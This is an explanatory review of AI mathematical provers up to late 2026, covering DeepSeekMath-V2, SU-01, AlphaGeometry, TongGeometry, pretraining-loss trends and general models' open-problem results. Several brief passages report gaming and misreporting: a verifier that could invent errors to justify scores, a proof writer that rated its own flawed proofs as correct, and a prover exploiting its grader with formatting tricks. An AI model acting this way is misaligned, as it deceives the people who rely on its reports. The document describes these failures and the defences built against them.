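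The grader, which Shao and colleagues call the verifier, learned by RL to list the problems in a proof and score it. Its reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and an expert's, so if it gave 0.5 to a proof that the expert had marked 0, it received a reward of 0.5.

Under this reward, a verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the correct low score and inventing errors to justify it. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues had experts rate the verifier's critiques and used the ratings to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the errors in a critique exist and whether they justify the score. Multiplying the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating raised the critiques' average quality, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96 without making the scores less accurate.

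The proof writer then trained against the verifier. It had to follow each proof with an assessment of its own work, and its reward was 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for the assessment. That mark is high only if the writer's score for itself matches the verifier's and the criticisms are genuine. With a sound assessment in the first and third rows, the possible rewards include these:

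| Proof | The writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 |
| Correct | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatally flawed | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatally flawed | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a failure therefore earns a higher reward than hiding it, but a correct proof earns a much higher one than either. Without this part of the training, the writer tended to rate its own proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

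As the writer improved, its errors became subtler, and experts needed more time to find them. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling in stages. The verifier examines each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks every error it reports. If enough critiques with the lowest score pass this check, the proof gets that score. If no examination finds a genuine error, the proof counts as correct. Unclear cases go to a human expert or are thrown out. This process replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training, and its labels agreed well with experts' in spot checks.

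The weak point is the rule for labeling proofs correct. An error that the verifier misses every time enters the training data as a correct argument, and the next verifier learns to accept it. Examining each proof more times reduces the risk from careless misses but does little about errors that every copy of the verifier misses, a weakness that Lean's kernel does not have.

A proof-writing model can also learn to exploit its grader. Li and colleagues used DeepSeekMath-V2 to grade SU-01's proofs in the second part of its RL. Before grading, a program replaces any response that contains stray formatting markers, broken boundaries between reasoning and answer, or severe repetition. This filter is meant to keep SU-01 from earning rewards for text that confuses the grader, but it stops only the tricks its designers anticipated.

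In this stage SU-01 also learned from its failures and its rare successes. When its attempts at a problem scored below 0.5 on average, it was given the failed proofs as new tasks and told to find the errors and write a corrected version. AlphaProof, by contrast, discarded its failures. When exactly one of SU-01's attempts at a problem succeeded, the system saved that proof and trained SU-01 on it again later, until SU-01 solved the problem in at least four new attempts.

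SU-01's RL took 200 training steps in total, each with eight attempts at 128 problems, or roughly 205,000 attempts, while STP generated 241 million proofs. SU-01's count is somewhat misleading because it leaves out the training of three other models it built on: its starting model, the teacher that wrote its examples and the grader that scored its proofs.

### How far the open models got

Both models depend on long searches during the test. DeepSeekMath-V2 begins with 64 proofs of a problem and examines each 64 times. In each round, it pairs each of the 64 best proofs with eight critiques and writes one revision per critique, adding 512 proofs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 examinations or after 16 rounds.

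Experts graded DeepSeekMath-V2's best proof for each problem. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, which is gold-medal level, and reached gold level on the 2024 Chinese olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. The Chinese olympiad and the Putnam took place about a year before the model appeared, so its training text may have included discussions of their solutions.

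SU-01 writes a proof, checks it for errors, revises it and checks again. On the 2026 US olympiad, its first drafts had a median length of 106,000 tokens, about as long as a novel, and its revisions had a median of 83,000. It scored 35 of 42 points, ten above the gold line and equal to the best of 340 human contestants. This score is better evidence than the Putnam result because the contest took place after the release of SU-01's starting model, teacher and grader. On the 2025 IMO it scored 35, exactly the gold line. Without the repeated checking, it scored 15 on the US olympiad and 21 on the IMO, although an automatic grader marked those attempts and human experts marked the ones with checking.

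SU-01 approached geometry very differently from AlphaGeometry. On one US olympiad problem, it turned the whole diagram into equations between complex numbers instead of looking for well-placed extra points, as contestants normally would. The two problems it failed were about arrangements in a grid and about a strategy. Li and colleagues describe the model as less reliable when a proof has to preserve a combinatorial structure, which was also AlphaProof's weakness. SU-01 never used Lean, so the difficulty of stating combinatorics formally cannot fully explain either system's weakness.

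Li and colleagues also argue that their training made SU-01 better at science in general, since its RL used only mathematics and physics. The evidence is mixed. On olympiad-style science questions, its chemistry score rose from the starting model's 57.5% to 69.4%, but its biology score fell from 27.5% to 25.0%. The fine-tuning examples also included other sciences, so the chemistry gain may not come from mathematics at all.

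### Who supplied what

| Entry | DeepSeekMath-V2 | SU-01 |
|---|---|---|
| Background text | Mostly human: the base model's pretraining | Mostly human: the starting model's pretraining |
| Problem statements | Human: 17,503 competition problems | Human: competition books, forums and courses |
| Proofs | Machine: drafts by an earlier model, then its own attempts | Machine: 338,000 examples by a larger model, then its own attempts |
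| Verdicts | Both: expert scores, then a verifier trained on them | Both: human answer keys, then DeepSeekMath-V2 |

The proofs row is surprising because neither model learned from human-written proofs, apart from whatever solutions were in the pretraining text. The phrase "human corpus versus synthetic data" therefore describes where a model's training starts more than all the data it learns from. A general model begins with human text and moves on to machine-made proofs, as AlphaProof did, while AlphaGeometry began with machine-made proofs.

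Human text still makes up most of the training data. SU-01's worked solutions amount to less than 3 billion tokens, about a hundredth of AlphaProof's pretraining corpus, which was itself small for a language model. The machine-made text, however, is concentrated on proving.

### Is human text running out as a source of gains?

People write new text far more slowly than developers have increased the size of their training runs. If progress depended only on adding more human-written text, pretraining would eventually stall.

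Much of the improvement in general models so far has come from better selection of their training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public data collections and yearly model designs from 2019 to 2025. Newer data cut the computing needed to reach the same scores by a factor of 12, while newer designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The later collections draw on the whole web, and some use a trained filter to pick the text that most improves a model.

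Patel and Han warn that large models may benefit less from careful data selection, because they have the capacity to use lower-quality text and strict filtering means they are trained repeatedly on the same text. They also point out that filtering a fixed supply of text has limits. They did not test whether model-written text can extend that supply, although they consider it obvious that the laboratories use such text widely.

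OpenAI's pretraining record is the most direct evidence from a leading laboratory. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of its base models, which are the models before fine-tuning and RL. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. With natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct token.

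*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's published loss figures, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. With other fits, the speed-up is between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly.

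Pretraining was therefore still improving in late 2026, and quickly. Whether human text deserves the credit is much less certain, for several reasons.

OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the models predict mathematical prose. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected that newer models train on more code, so a code test would overstate their improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured 19 open models on code, web text and a third mixture, and found that the choice of text made little difference to the overall trend. This partly answers Ord's objection, but the laboratories' own models may have been trained on a different mix. OpenAI also says its sample is small.

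The drop may also be a one-off. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research and the extra computing power arrived together in early 2026. If so, the steep line shows a laboratory catching up. Public information is not enough to test this explanation because it does not include the computing budget for each model, a gap that Raschka also regrets.

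Finally, the gains between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, came mostly from the later stages of training. Pretraining loss hardly changed over that period, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss, GPT-4o and o3. They scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability, and RL accounts for much of the difference.

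Ivanov estimated this for open models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, newer ones scored higher by about 6.9 points a year on the same kind of index. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so roughly half of the progress (with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than better text prediction. These are general scores, and the share for proving theorems could be quite different. SU-01's results suggest that it may be larger, since the model's ability to write hard proofs rose sixfold with no further pretraining.

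### What the strongest models leave undisclosed

The developers of the leading models of December 2026 have not disclosed how much text these models trained on, how much of it other models wrote, or how much was mathematics. They also have not disclosed who or what wrote the worked solutions, how many attempts the models made in RL, or whether the verdicts on those attempts came from answer keys, model graders, Lean or all of these. OpenAI described the model behind its gold-medal score at the 2025 IMO in general terms, without disclosing its training data. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that laboratories rarely share even a loss record.

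This limits what anyone can conclude from the models' achievements. When a general model solves an open problem, nobody can tell whether to credit human text or machine-made proofs, because the model may have practised on millions of such proofs. It is also unknown how a general model would compare with a system like AlphaProof given the same computing budget.

The open models reached olympiad gold with only human background text, human problems, machine-written solutions and model graders. The leading laboratories may have reached their much stronger results by scaling up the same method, or by adding something the open models lack, such as large amounts of Lean.

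## What happens when only the training data changes?

SU-01 and AlphaProof can both solve olympiad algebra, but they differ in size, search method and grading as well as in training data, so we can't tell from their scores what the data contributed. In a controlled comparison, researchers train the same model twice, changing one part of the data, and test both copies on the same problems. Such experiments are rare because each one requires an additional training run. Most of the useful ones involve either geometry, where a small model can learn from scratch, or small general models, where researchers vary the text used for training before reinforcement learning.

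### Human mathematics first, or synthetic theorems only

The first AlphaGeometry model had its own tiny vocabulary and geometry notation, so it could not build on a model already trained on some mathematics. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* describes two experiments that removed this obstacle. Models with vocabularies of a few thousand tokens solved as many olympiad problems as models with a large language model's 300,000-token vocabulary. Chervonyi and colleagues then translated all the training data into English, so that `coll a d g` became "a d g are collinear". A model trained on the translation did as well as one of the same size trained on the original notation.

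They could therefore take a Gemini model with 3.3 billion parameters, already trained on public mathematical datasets, and continue its training on the synthetic geometry theorems. For comparison, they trained a model of the same size on the same theorems from random weights. The pretrained model began with a lower loss on the proofs, but after about 200 billion tokens of geometry the two losses had converged. The two models solved about the same number of the 50 IMO problems.

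Pretraining on human mathematics gave the model an early advantage that disappeared by the end of training. However, the test could have shown only a small lasting advantage, because the geometry language can express only 44 of the 50 problems and a single search with one model already solves 38. Wider knowledge of algebra or analysis would also be little help in proposing extra points, and the generator had already given the model plenty of practice at that.

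The pretrained model was still useful because it proposed somewhat different points from the model trained from scratch. Variety matters a lot in this kind of search. When Chervonyi and colleagues took only the most probable output, without a search, their models solved 2 of the 26 problems that need extra points, compared with 9 when they took 32 varied samples. The full system's parallel searches share what they prove, so a point that fails to finish one proof may still supply a step for another.

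It is unclear how much of this gain comes from human mathematics. The full system solved 42 problems, four more than a single search, but it also added models of other sizes, several shapes of search, and models that received the diagram as an image. The image models were no better alone than the text models, yet they also helped in combination. This suggests that any difference in training would have helped, whether or not it involved human text.

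### How much synthetic data does geometry need?

Trinh and colleagues retrained the first AlphaGeometry on 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its theorems. With 20%, it solved 21 of the 30 problems, compared with 25 for the full set. If the 20% sample was random, it contained about 1.8 million examples with an added point. Reducing the search had a similar effect: with all the data, but a beam of 8 lists of constructions instead of 512, AlphaGeometry also solved 21.

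AlphaGeometry2's learning curve has a similar shape. The engine solves 16 problems alone, and a fully trained model using a single search solves 22 more. Half of those 22 came within the first 200 million training tokens, roughly a thousandth of the 200 billion at which the 3.3-billion-parameter models converged. The model probably learns common constructions early, such as midpoints and feet of perpendiculars, and these are enough for many problems. The curve is weaker evidence about how many distinct theorems a model needs, because the amount of training grows with the amount of data.

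Chervonyi and colleagues found that larger models had lower loss on the proofs, including those of past IMO problems, but that the 3.3-billion-parameter model solved no more problems than smaller ones. They measured loss on the entire proof, while the search uses only the proposed points, and a problem may have several good solutions besides the one in the test data.

### Random diagrams or human guidance

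TongGeometry builds diagrams step by step, using statistics from 196 human olympiad problems to guide the search, rather than relying on purely random diagrams as AlphaGeometry and its successor do (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024, *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*). It also stores promising intermediate diagrams, including configurations that olympiad coaches know well, and restarts from them.

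TongGeometry's generator ran on 10,368 processor cores for 30 days, or about 7.5 million core-hours, compared with about 7.2 million for AlphaGeometry's. It produced 6.7 billion problems that require an added point, 4.1 billion of them symmetric, while AlphaGeometry's produced 9 million. The totals are not quite comparable, because TongGeometry's problems come from about 71 million distinct combinations of diagram and added points, with about 95 problems for each.

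Zhang and colleagues submitted four generated problems to a Beijing qualifying contest, whose organisers used one, and six to a US olympiad, whose organisers shortlisted two. AlphaGeometry solved only three of the ten. Guidance from human problems evidently helps a generator produce problems that people like, although a strong student and an IMO gold medallist also helped pick the entries.

It is harder to tell whether the guidance produces better training data. TongGeometry and the full AlphaGeometry2, whose training data started from random diagrams, both solved all 30 problems on AlphaGeometry's test, so the test cannot show which is better. Each solved 28 in a reduced form, TongGeometry without its value model, which estimates how many steps remain, and AlphaGeometry2 with a single search. The systems also have different engines, models and hardware, which makes it hard to isolate the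 effect of the training data.

On a second test, of 225 olympiad problems, TongGeometry solved 183 and the first AlphaGeometry 102.

| System | Engine alone | With language models | Problems added by the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 74 | 102 | 28 |
| TongGeometry without its value model | 101 | 177 | 76 |
| TongGeometry | 101 | 183 | 82 |

TongGeometry's models add far more than AlphaGeometry's, which could reflect better training data. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing language models instead of training a small one from scratch, so their models had also learned from human text. They also drew the test from the same 196 problems that supplied the generator's statistics. The training data contains none of the test problems but probably resembles them. Running the generator with and without the statistics, then training the same model on each output, would isolate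 the effect of guidance. Zhang and colleagues' ablation removes only the value model.

### Does earlier text limit what RL can add?

For general models, researchers instead ask whether the text a model learns from before RL determines how much RL can achieve. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that it does, because a small set of fine-tuning examples can bring out long chains of reasoning. The paper infers that the ability must already be present after pretraining and that later training can only draw it out. This is an interpretation of one result. Several other groups have tested the idea by changing the earlier text and keeping the RL the same.

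In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the same RL to two open models with 3 billion parameters, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. Qwen improved on mathematics from simple to difficult, while Llama barely improved and sometimes got worse. Llama tended to give a final answer at once and then repeat itself until it reached the length limit, so these attempts contained no reasoning for RL to reinforce.

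They then gave Llama mid-training, a further stage of pretraining on a narrower corpus, and ran the same RL again. With 20 billion tokens from FineMath-4plus, a collection of mathematical web pages, Llama gained little and still fell into repetition. The same amount of MegaMath-Web-Pro, a more refined corpus derived from MegaMath, brought large gains. With more text of this quality, Llama's scores after RL rose further at 70 billion tokens and again at 100 billion. Before RL, the 70-billion and 100-billion versions had scored about the same, so ordinary tests of the base model did not reveal a difference that affected later training. After a total of 220 billion tokens of mid-training, the Llama model matched Qwen.

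The best corpora in this experiment were only partly written by humans. For the largest, a language model graded a sample of web pages for their usefulness in studying mathematics, a small classifier trained on those grades selected pages, and the language model then rewrote them. So although *OctoThinker* shows that the quality of mathematical text affects later RL, it does not compare human writing with machine writing.

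*Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger NVIDIA experiment that pretrained several 8-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 1 trillion tokens. The baseline learned only from a general corpus, which already included mathematics and code. For the other models, questions with reasoned answers replaced a fifth of that corpus. All the models were then fine-tuned, and the baseline and the strongest alternative went on to the same RL. The table gives average scores on four mathematics tests, two of them based on the AIME, a hard American school contest.

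| Stage | Baseline | With reasoning data in pretraining | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 34.5% | 64.7% | 30.2 |
| After RL | 46.1% | 64.8% | 18.8 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that reasoning data must come early, and that the lead it gives keeps growing through the later stages. The final gap is large: on the 2024 AIME, the model trained on reasoning data early scored 45% and the baseline 12%. But on these four tests the lead shrank during RL, which raised the baseline's score by nearly 12 points and hardly changed the stronger model's. In a separate comparison they report a higher score for the fine-tuned baseline, 42.8%, but even with that score the gap narrows from 22 points to 19.

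They also tested whether more fine-tuning would let the baseline catch up. Doubling the fine-tuning data raised its mathematics score from 34.5% to 48.1%, close to the 50.5% of the weakest model with reasoning data but far below the 64.7% of the strongest. This was a fairly mild test, because the strongest model had trained on about 200 billion tokens of reasoning data during pretraining. RL lasted for only one pass through its problems, so the experiment shows how far each model got on a fixed budget. It doesn't show whether further RL would have kept helping.

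The models with the best scores trained on a collection of 336 billion tokens, a little over half of it mathematics. The best of them also trained on 1.2 million carefully chosen examples with long solutions from stronger models. The benefit came from including worked reasoning early in training. Some of that reasoning was machine-written, which matters when comparing human-written and machine-generated data.

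The amount of pretraining also matters. Shen, Li and colleagues (*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, 2026) studied this in chess, where they could control every stage of training. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning, and ran RL on puzzles with checkable answers. They then repeated the experiment in mathematics with a 1-billion-parameter model. Versions with longer pretraining improved faster under RL and reached higher final performance.

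More pretraining does not always increase what RL can add. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, built artificial reasoning tasks so that they knew exactly what each model had practised. They gave every model 128 attempts at each task and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measures whether a model can solve a task at all, while a single attempt mostly measures how reliably it does so. RL added new abilities only if pretraining had left room for improvement and the practice problems were difficult but still within reach. NVIDIA's stronger model still had plenty to learn in mathematics, since it scored 34% on the 2025 AIME, but RL may have done so little for it because the practice problems were too easy.

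In these experiments, the text a model trains on before RL affects how well it performs when RL begins and how quickly it improves. None of them ran RL long enough to show whether a model that starts out worse also ends up worse. AlphaGeometry2's two models did allow that comparison, but for training on synthetic theorems.

### AlphaProof's missing comparison

For a Lean prover, the equivalent experiment would be to retrain AlphaProof without its 300 billion tokens of human text, or without Mathlib. The supplementary information to the paper by Hubert and colleagues reports no such run. It breaks down results by subject and computing budget, but they all come from a system that had gone through every training stage.

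According to the settings in the supplement, fine-tuning on Mathlib took 500 training steps with 4,096 examples each, enough to go through the 300,000 human-written pairs of proof state and tactic about seven times. A tenth of every batch in the main RL phase, when AlphaProof was meant to be teaching itself, also came from Mathlib, so it trained on each human pair roughly 1,400 more times. Nobody has published a measurement of what the Mathlib data contributed during that phase.

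### Why Go could do without human games

The best-known success of training without human data is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017. The original AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero was given only the rules and began with random moves. After three days of self-play, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

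That match was not a controlled comparison, because AlphaGo Zero also had a new network design and a simpler search. DeepMind ran a closer test by training a network of the same design to imitate expert human games. The imitator was better at predicting professional players' moves, but the self-taught player became stronger within a day. The early advantage from human data also disappeared in AlphaGeometry2, but there the two models only drew level.

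Several features of Go made this possible, and mathematics in general has few of them.

| | Go | Synthetic plane geometry | Mathematics in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The empty board | Random diagrams from a fixed list of constructions | Statements that someone must supply or invent |
| Choices at each step | At most 362 | Finite deductions, but unlimited extra points | Unlimited |
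| End of an attempt | Every game has a winner | The engine runs out of new facts | A search can continue forever |
| Difficulty of practice | Rises with the opponent, which is the player itself | Varies with the random diagram | Depends on how the developers choose problems |
| Final test | The same game | Problems that people set | Problems that people set |

The unlimited choices are a problem because some proof steps require a new idea. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* gives two examples: a witness, which is a specific object that proves a statement of the form "there exists an x", and a cut, which is a lemma introduced in the middle of a proof. For example, to prove that there is a prime larger than any given n, one can take a prime factor of n! + 1. No fixed list of moves contains n! + 1, and an untrained prover would almost never find it by chance, whereas an untrained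 Go network can find a winning move by playing at random.

A Go player can also learn from losing, because some of its moves were probably bad and the winner's moves are examples of better ones. A prover that runs out of time usually has no better moves to learn from.

Finally, every game AlphaGo Zero played against itself was practice for the game people would judge it on, but a prover can invent theorems that don't help it prove the ones people test it with.

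Geometry shares enough features with Go for training from scratch to work, and Minimo had some of the same advantages because it worked only in small areas of mathematics.

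## Which approach went further by the end of 2026?

Nobody has run controlled comparisons like these on the strongest provers, so comparisons at full scale must rely on what each system has proved. One approach can go further than another by solving harder problems, covering more subjects, or continuing to improve after the other has levelled off. A system may do well on one measure and badly on another. AlphaGeometry2, for example, outscores an average gold medallist but works only in plane geometry.

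Two kinds of system competed in 2025 and 2026: formal provers such as AlphaProof, and general models such as OpenAI's GPT series and Google's Gemini. Both started from human text. None of the 2026 results below came from a network trained only on machine-made theorems. That approach has so far gone no further than plane geometry and Minimo's small axiom systems.

By December 2026 general models were ahead on all three measures. It is much less clear that human-written text put them there.

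### Competitions stopped separating the approaches

In July 2025 experimental general models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six IMO problems, for a gold-medal score of 35 points. They read the problems and wrote the proofs in English within the contestants' time limit. A year earlier, AlphaProof had needed people to translate the problems and up to three days to solve one. Alexander Wei, who announced OpenAI's result, wrote that the company achieved it through general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing during the test, "not via narrow, task-specific methodology". Google DeepMind's entry, a version of Gemini, was slightly more specialised because its developers gave it worked solutions and general advice about IMO problems.

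Formal provers did as well that summer. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a collection of research problems in Lean, credits two of them with results equivalent to gold: Harmonic's Aristotle and Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance. The Putnam contest in December 2025 didn't separate the approaches either. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) reports that Seed-Prover 1.5, which ByteDance trained to call tools while it works on a proof, solved 11 of the 12 problems. AxiomProver, from the company Axiom, and Numina-Lean-Agent, an open system, each solved all 12.

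Numina's system shows how much a formal result can depend on reasoning in ordinary language. It runs Claude Opus 4.5, a general model from Anthropic, and can consult a second general model that drafts proofs in words. Without the second model, it solved only four of the 12 problems, according to Moalla and colleagues. Numina's developers also designed a special workflow for the hardest problem, with a $1,000 budget. Moalla and colleagues gave the same 12 statements to GPT-5.2 in h1, their simple loop that lets a model edit a Lean file, read the error messages and try again. GPT-5.2 solved all 12 without a second model, and the hardest cost $81.52.

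A newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO in the same loop, with one run per problem. This isn't a contest score, because Axiom supplied the problems already translated into Lean and the loop has no four-and-a-half-hour limit. Successful attempts across all of Moalla and colleagues' experiments ran for up to 95 hours. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol proved twice as many problems as the three AlphaProof proved in 2024, and it did so without a specialised prover.

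### General models and open problems

Open problems are a harder and cleaner test than contest problems because they have no known solutions. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. The model proved that it can grow faster than that. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the proof came from a straightforward query to a chatbot, and the field's top journal would probably have published it if people had written it without AI.

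Results in other subjects followed over the summer. In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The conjecture concerned when a map given by polynomials has an inverse also given by polynomials. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if no single edge holds two parts of a network together, the network has a set of closed loops that together use every edge exactly twice. The boundaries of a cube's six faces, for example, use each of its edges twice. Scientific American reported that the model had needed little more than an instruction not to give up, and quoted the mathematician Noga Alon, who was surprised that the proof is short. Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta Magazine that a language model had also found a complex structure on the six-dimensional sphere,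 something mathematicians had sought since 1947.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a three-dimensional fluid that obeys them and starts out moving smoothly always continues to do so. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, proved that it does not always do so. In the solution, a smooth external force acts on a fluid at rest. The fluid forms a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time, although its total energy stays finite.

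OpenAI's account gives an unusually detailed picture of how the search went:

1. On 1 September its researchers started groups of agents, which are copies of a model that can use tools and work unsupervised, on every open Millennium problem and a few others. The model was an unreleased one. The agents could run code, exchange messages within their group, and read a cached copy of the internet.
2. The researchers gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that would prove smoothness and other groups the versions that would disprove it.
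3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem in about 50 hours. They showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can break down without any external force.
4. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.
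5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the solution 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, as much text as AlphaProof's pretraining corpus. They wrote 130 billion of those while solving Navier–Stokes. OpenAI's executives put the cost of the solution in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The blogger Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

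The next release needed far less computing per result. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, with an average result using about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000. It reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and that 42% come with a complete Lean proof. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9% of them. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

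These results are strong evidence of breadth, because they cover most broad areas of mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 are counterexamples, where a single object settles the question, and the rest needed general arguments. One paper concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a procedure that can tell whether any polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no procedure works for whole-number solutions, and the model proved the same for fractions. Another paper concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, although this result took more than OpenAI's standard procedure.

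Six weeks later Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself. He released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, about seven times the size of Mathlib. The same day, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a Navier–Stokes result stronger than OpenAI's, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Riemann proof took much more human effort than most of the October results. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a Quanta report that Alpöge's work was expert-guided and took months, while most of OpenAI's results came from a single prompt. The proof is therefore better evidence of what people can do with a general model than of what the model can do alone.

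The most recent result, dated 4 December, is OpenAI's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which said that any smooth space with the same continuous shape as the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. OpenAI's six papers also show that there are infinitely many exceptions. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one exception, which is enough to refute the conjecture.

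### What the formal provers added

Provers trained on Lean also solved open problems in 2026, but a general model often supplied the idea. An early example is problem 728 in an online catalogue of Erdős's problems. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) calls it the first Erdős problem regarded as fully resolved by an AI system without human help. A user, Kevin Barreto, operated the system, which combined GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle. GPT-5.2 Pro worked out an argument, and Aristotle produced the final proof in Lean.

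The problem is to find how large k can be when a! × b! divides n! × k!, where k = a + b − n and a and b are not too close to n. The proof shows that k can be around any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n. It sets n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, which simplifies the condition to the binomial coefficient C(m + k, k) dividing C(2m, m). For example, when m = 3 and k = 2, the coefficients are 10 and 20, so the condition holds.

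The proof then checks one prime p at a time. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Kummer, the exponent of p in C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. In base 2, for example, 3 is written 11, and 11 + 11 = 110 takes two carries, so C(6, 3) = 20 is divisible by 2² but not by 2³. The divisibility holds if doubling m produces enough carries in every base. For primes above 2k this is automatic. For smaller primes, the proof uses an m that has many large digits in each base and for which none of the numbers m + 1 to m + k is divisible by an unusually high power of p. A counting argument shows that when M is large, at least one number from M to 2M meets these conditions.

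Most of this has precedents in the human literature. Sothanaphan notes that the strategy resembles earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance on the divisors of C(2m, m). A model trained on number theory papers would have seen many arguments of this kind, though that doesn't show which ones it used.

Two other Erdős problems followed the same pattern. According to *LeanMarathon*, an agent built on Gemini solved the main case of problem 1051 by itself, and output from GPT-5.4 Pro suggested the method for problem 1196. LeanMarathon's system wrote both proofs in Lean only afterwards. Aristotle failed to formalize either paper after tens of hours, so a formal prover was no longer sure to lead even at translating proofs into Lean. AxiomProver has a stronger claim to research results of its own, since it solved and formalized Fel's conjecture, which concerns sets of whole numbers that are closed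 under addition.

The largest effort was Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, described in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026). Agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro write proof sketches, which are Lean files that compile but leave some steps unproved. The system keeps a population of sketches, uses another Gemini model to rank them, and picks promising ones for further work. Agents can send individual missing steps to AlphaProof. The system solved 9 of the 353 Erdős problems it attempted, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also settled 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) and a 15-year-old question in algebraic geometry.

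AlphaProof Nexus solved research problems a few months before the general models had their largest successes. But in this system a general model proposes a plan for the proof, and the network trained on formal proofs fills in gaps.

### The same conjectures for both

The 492 OEIS conjectures allow a direct comparison. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) gave them to general models with only a few basic tools, including a command line, a text editor and Lean with Mathlib. A model could spend up to $50 on each conjecture and succeeded if it proved the conjecture or its negation. To prevent cheating, a separate checker compared each proof with a clean copy of the original statement.

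| System | Conjectures settled, of 492 |
|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 9% |
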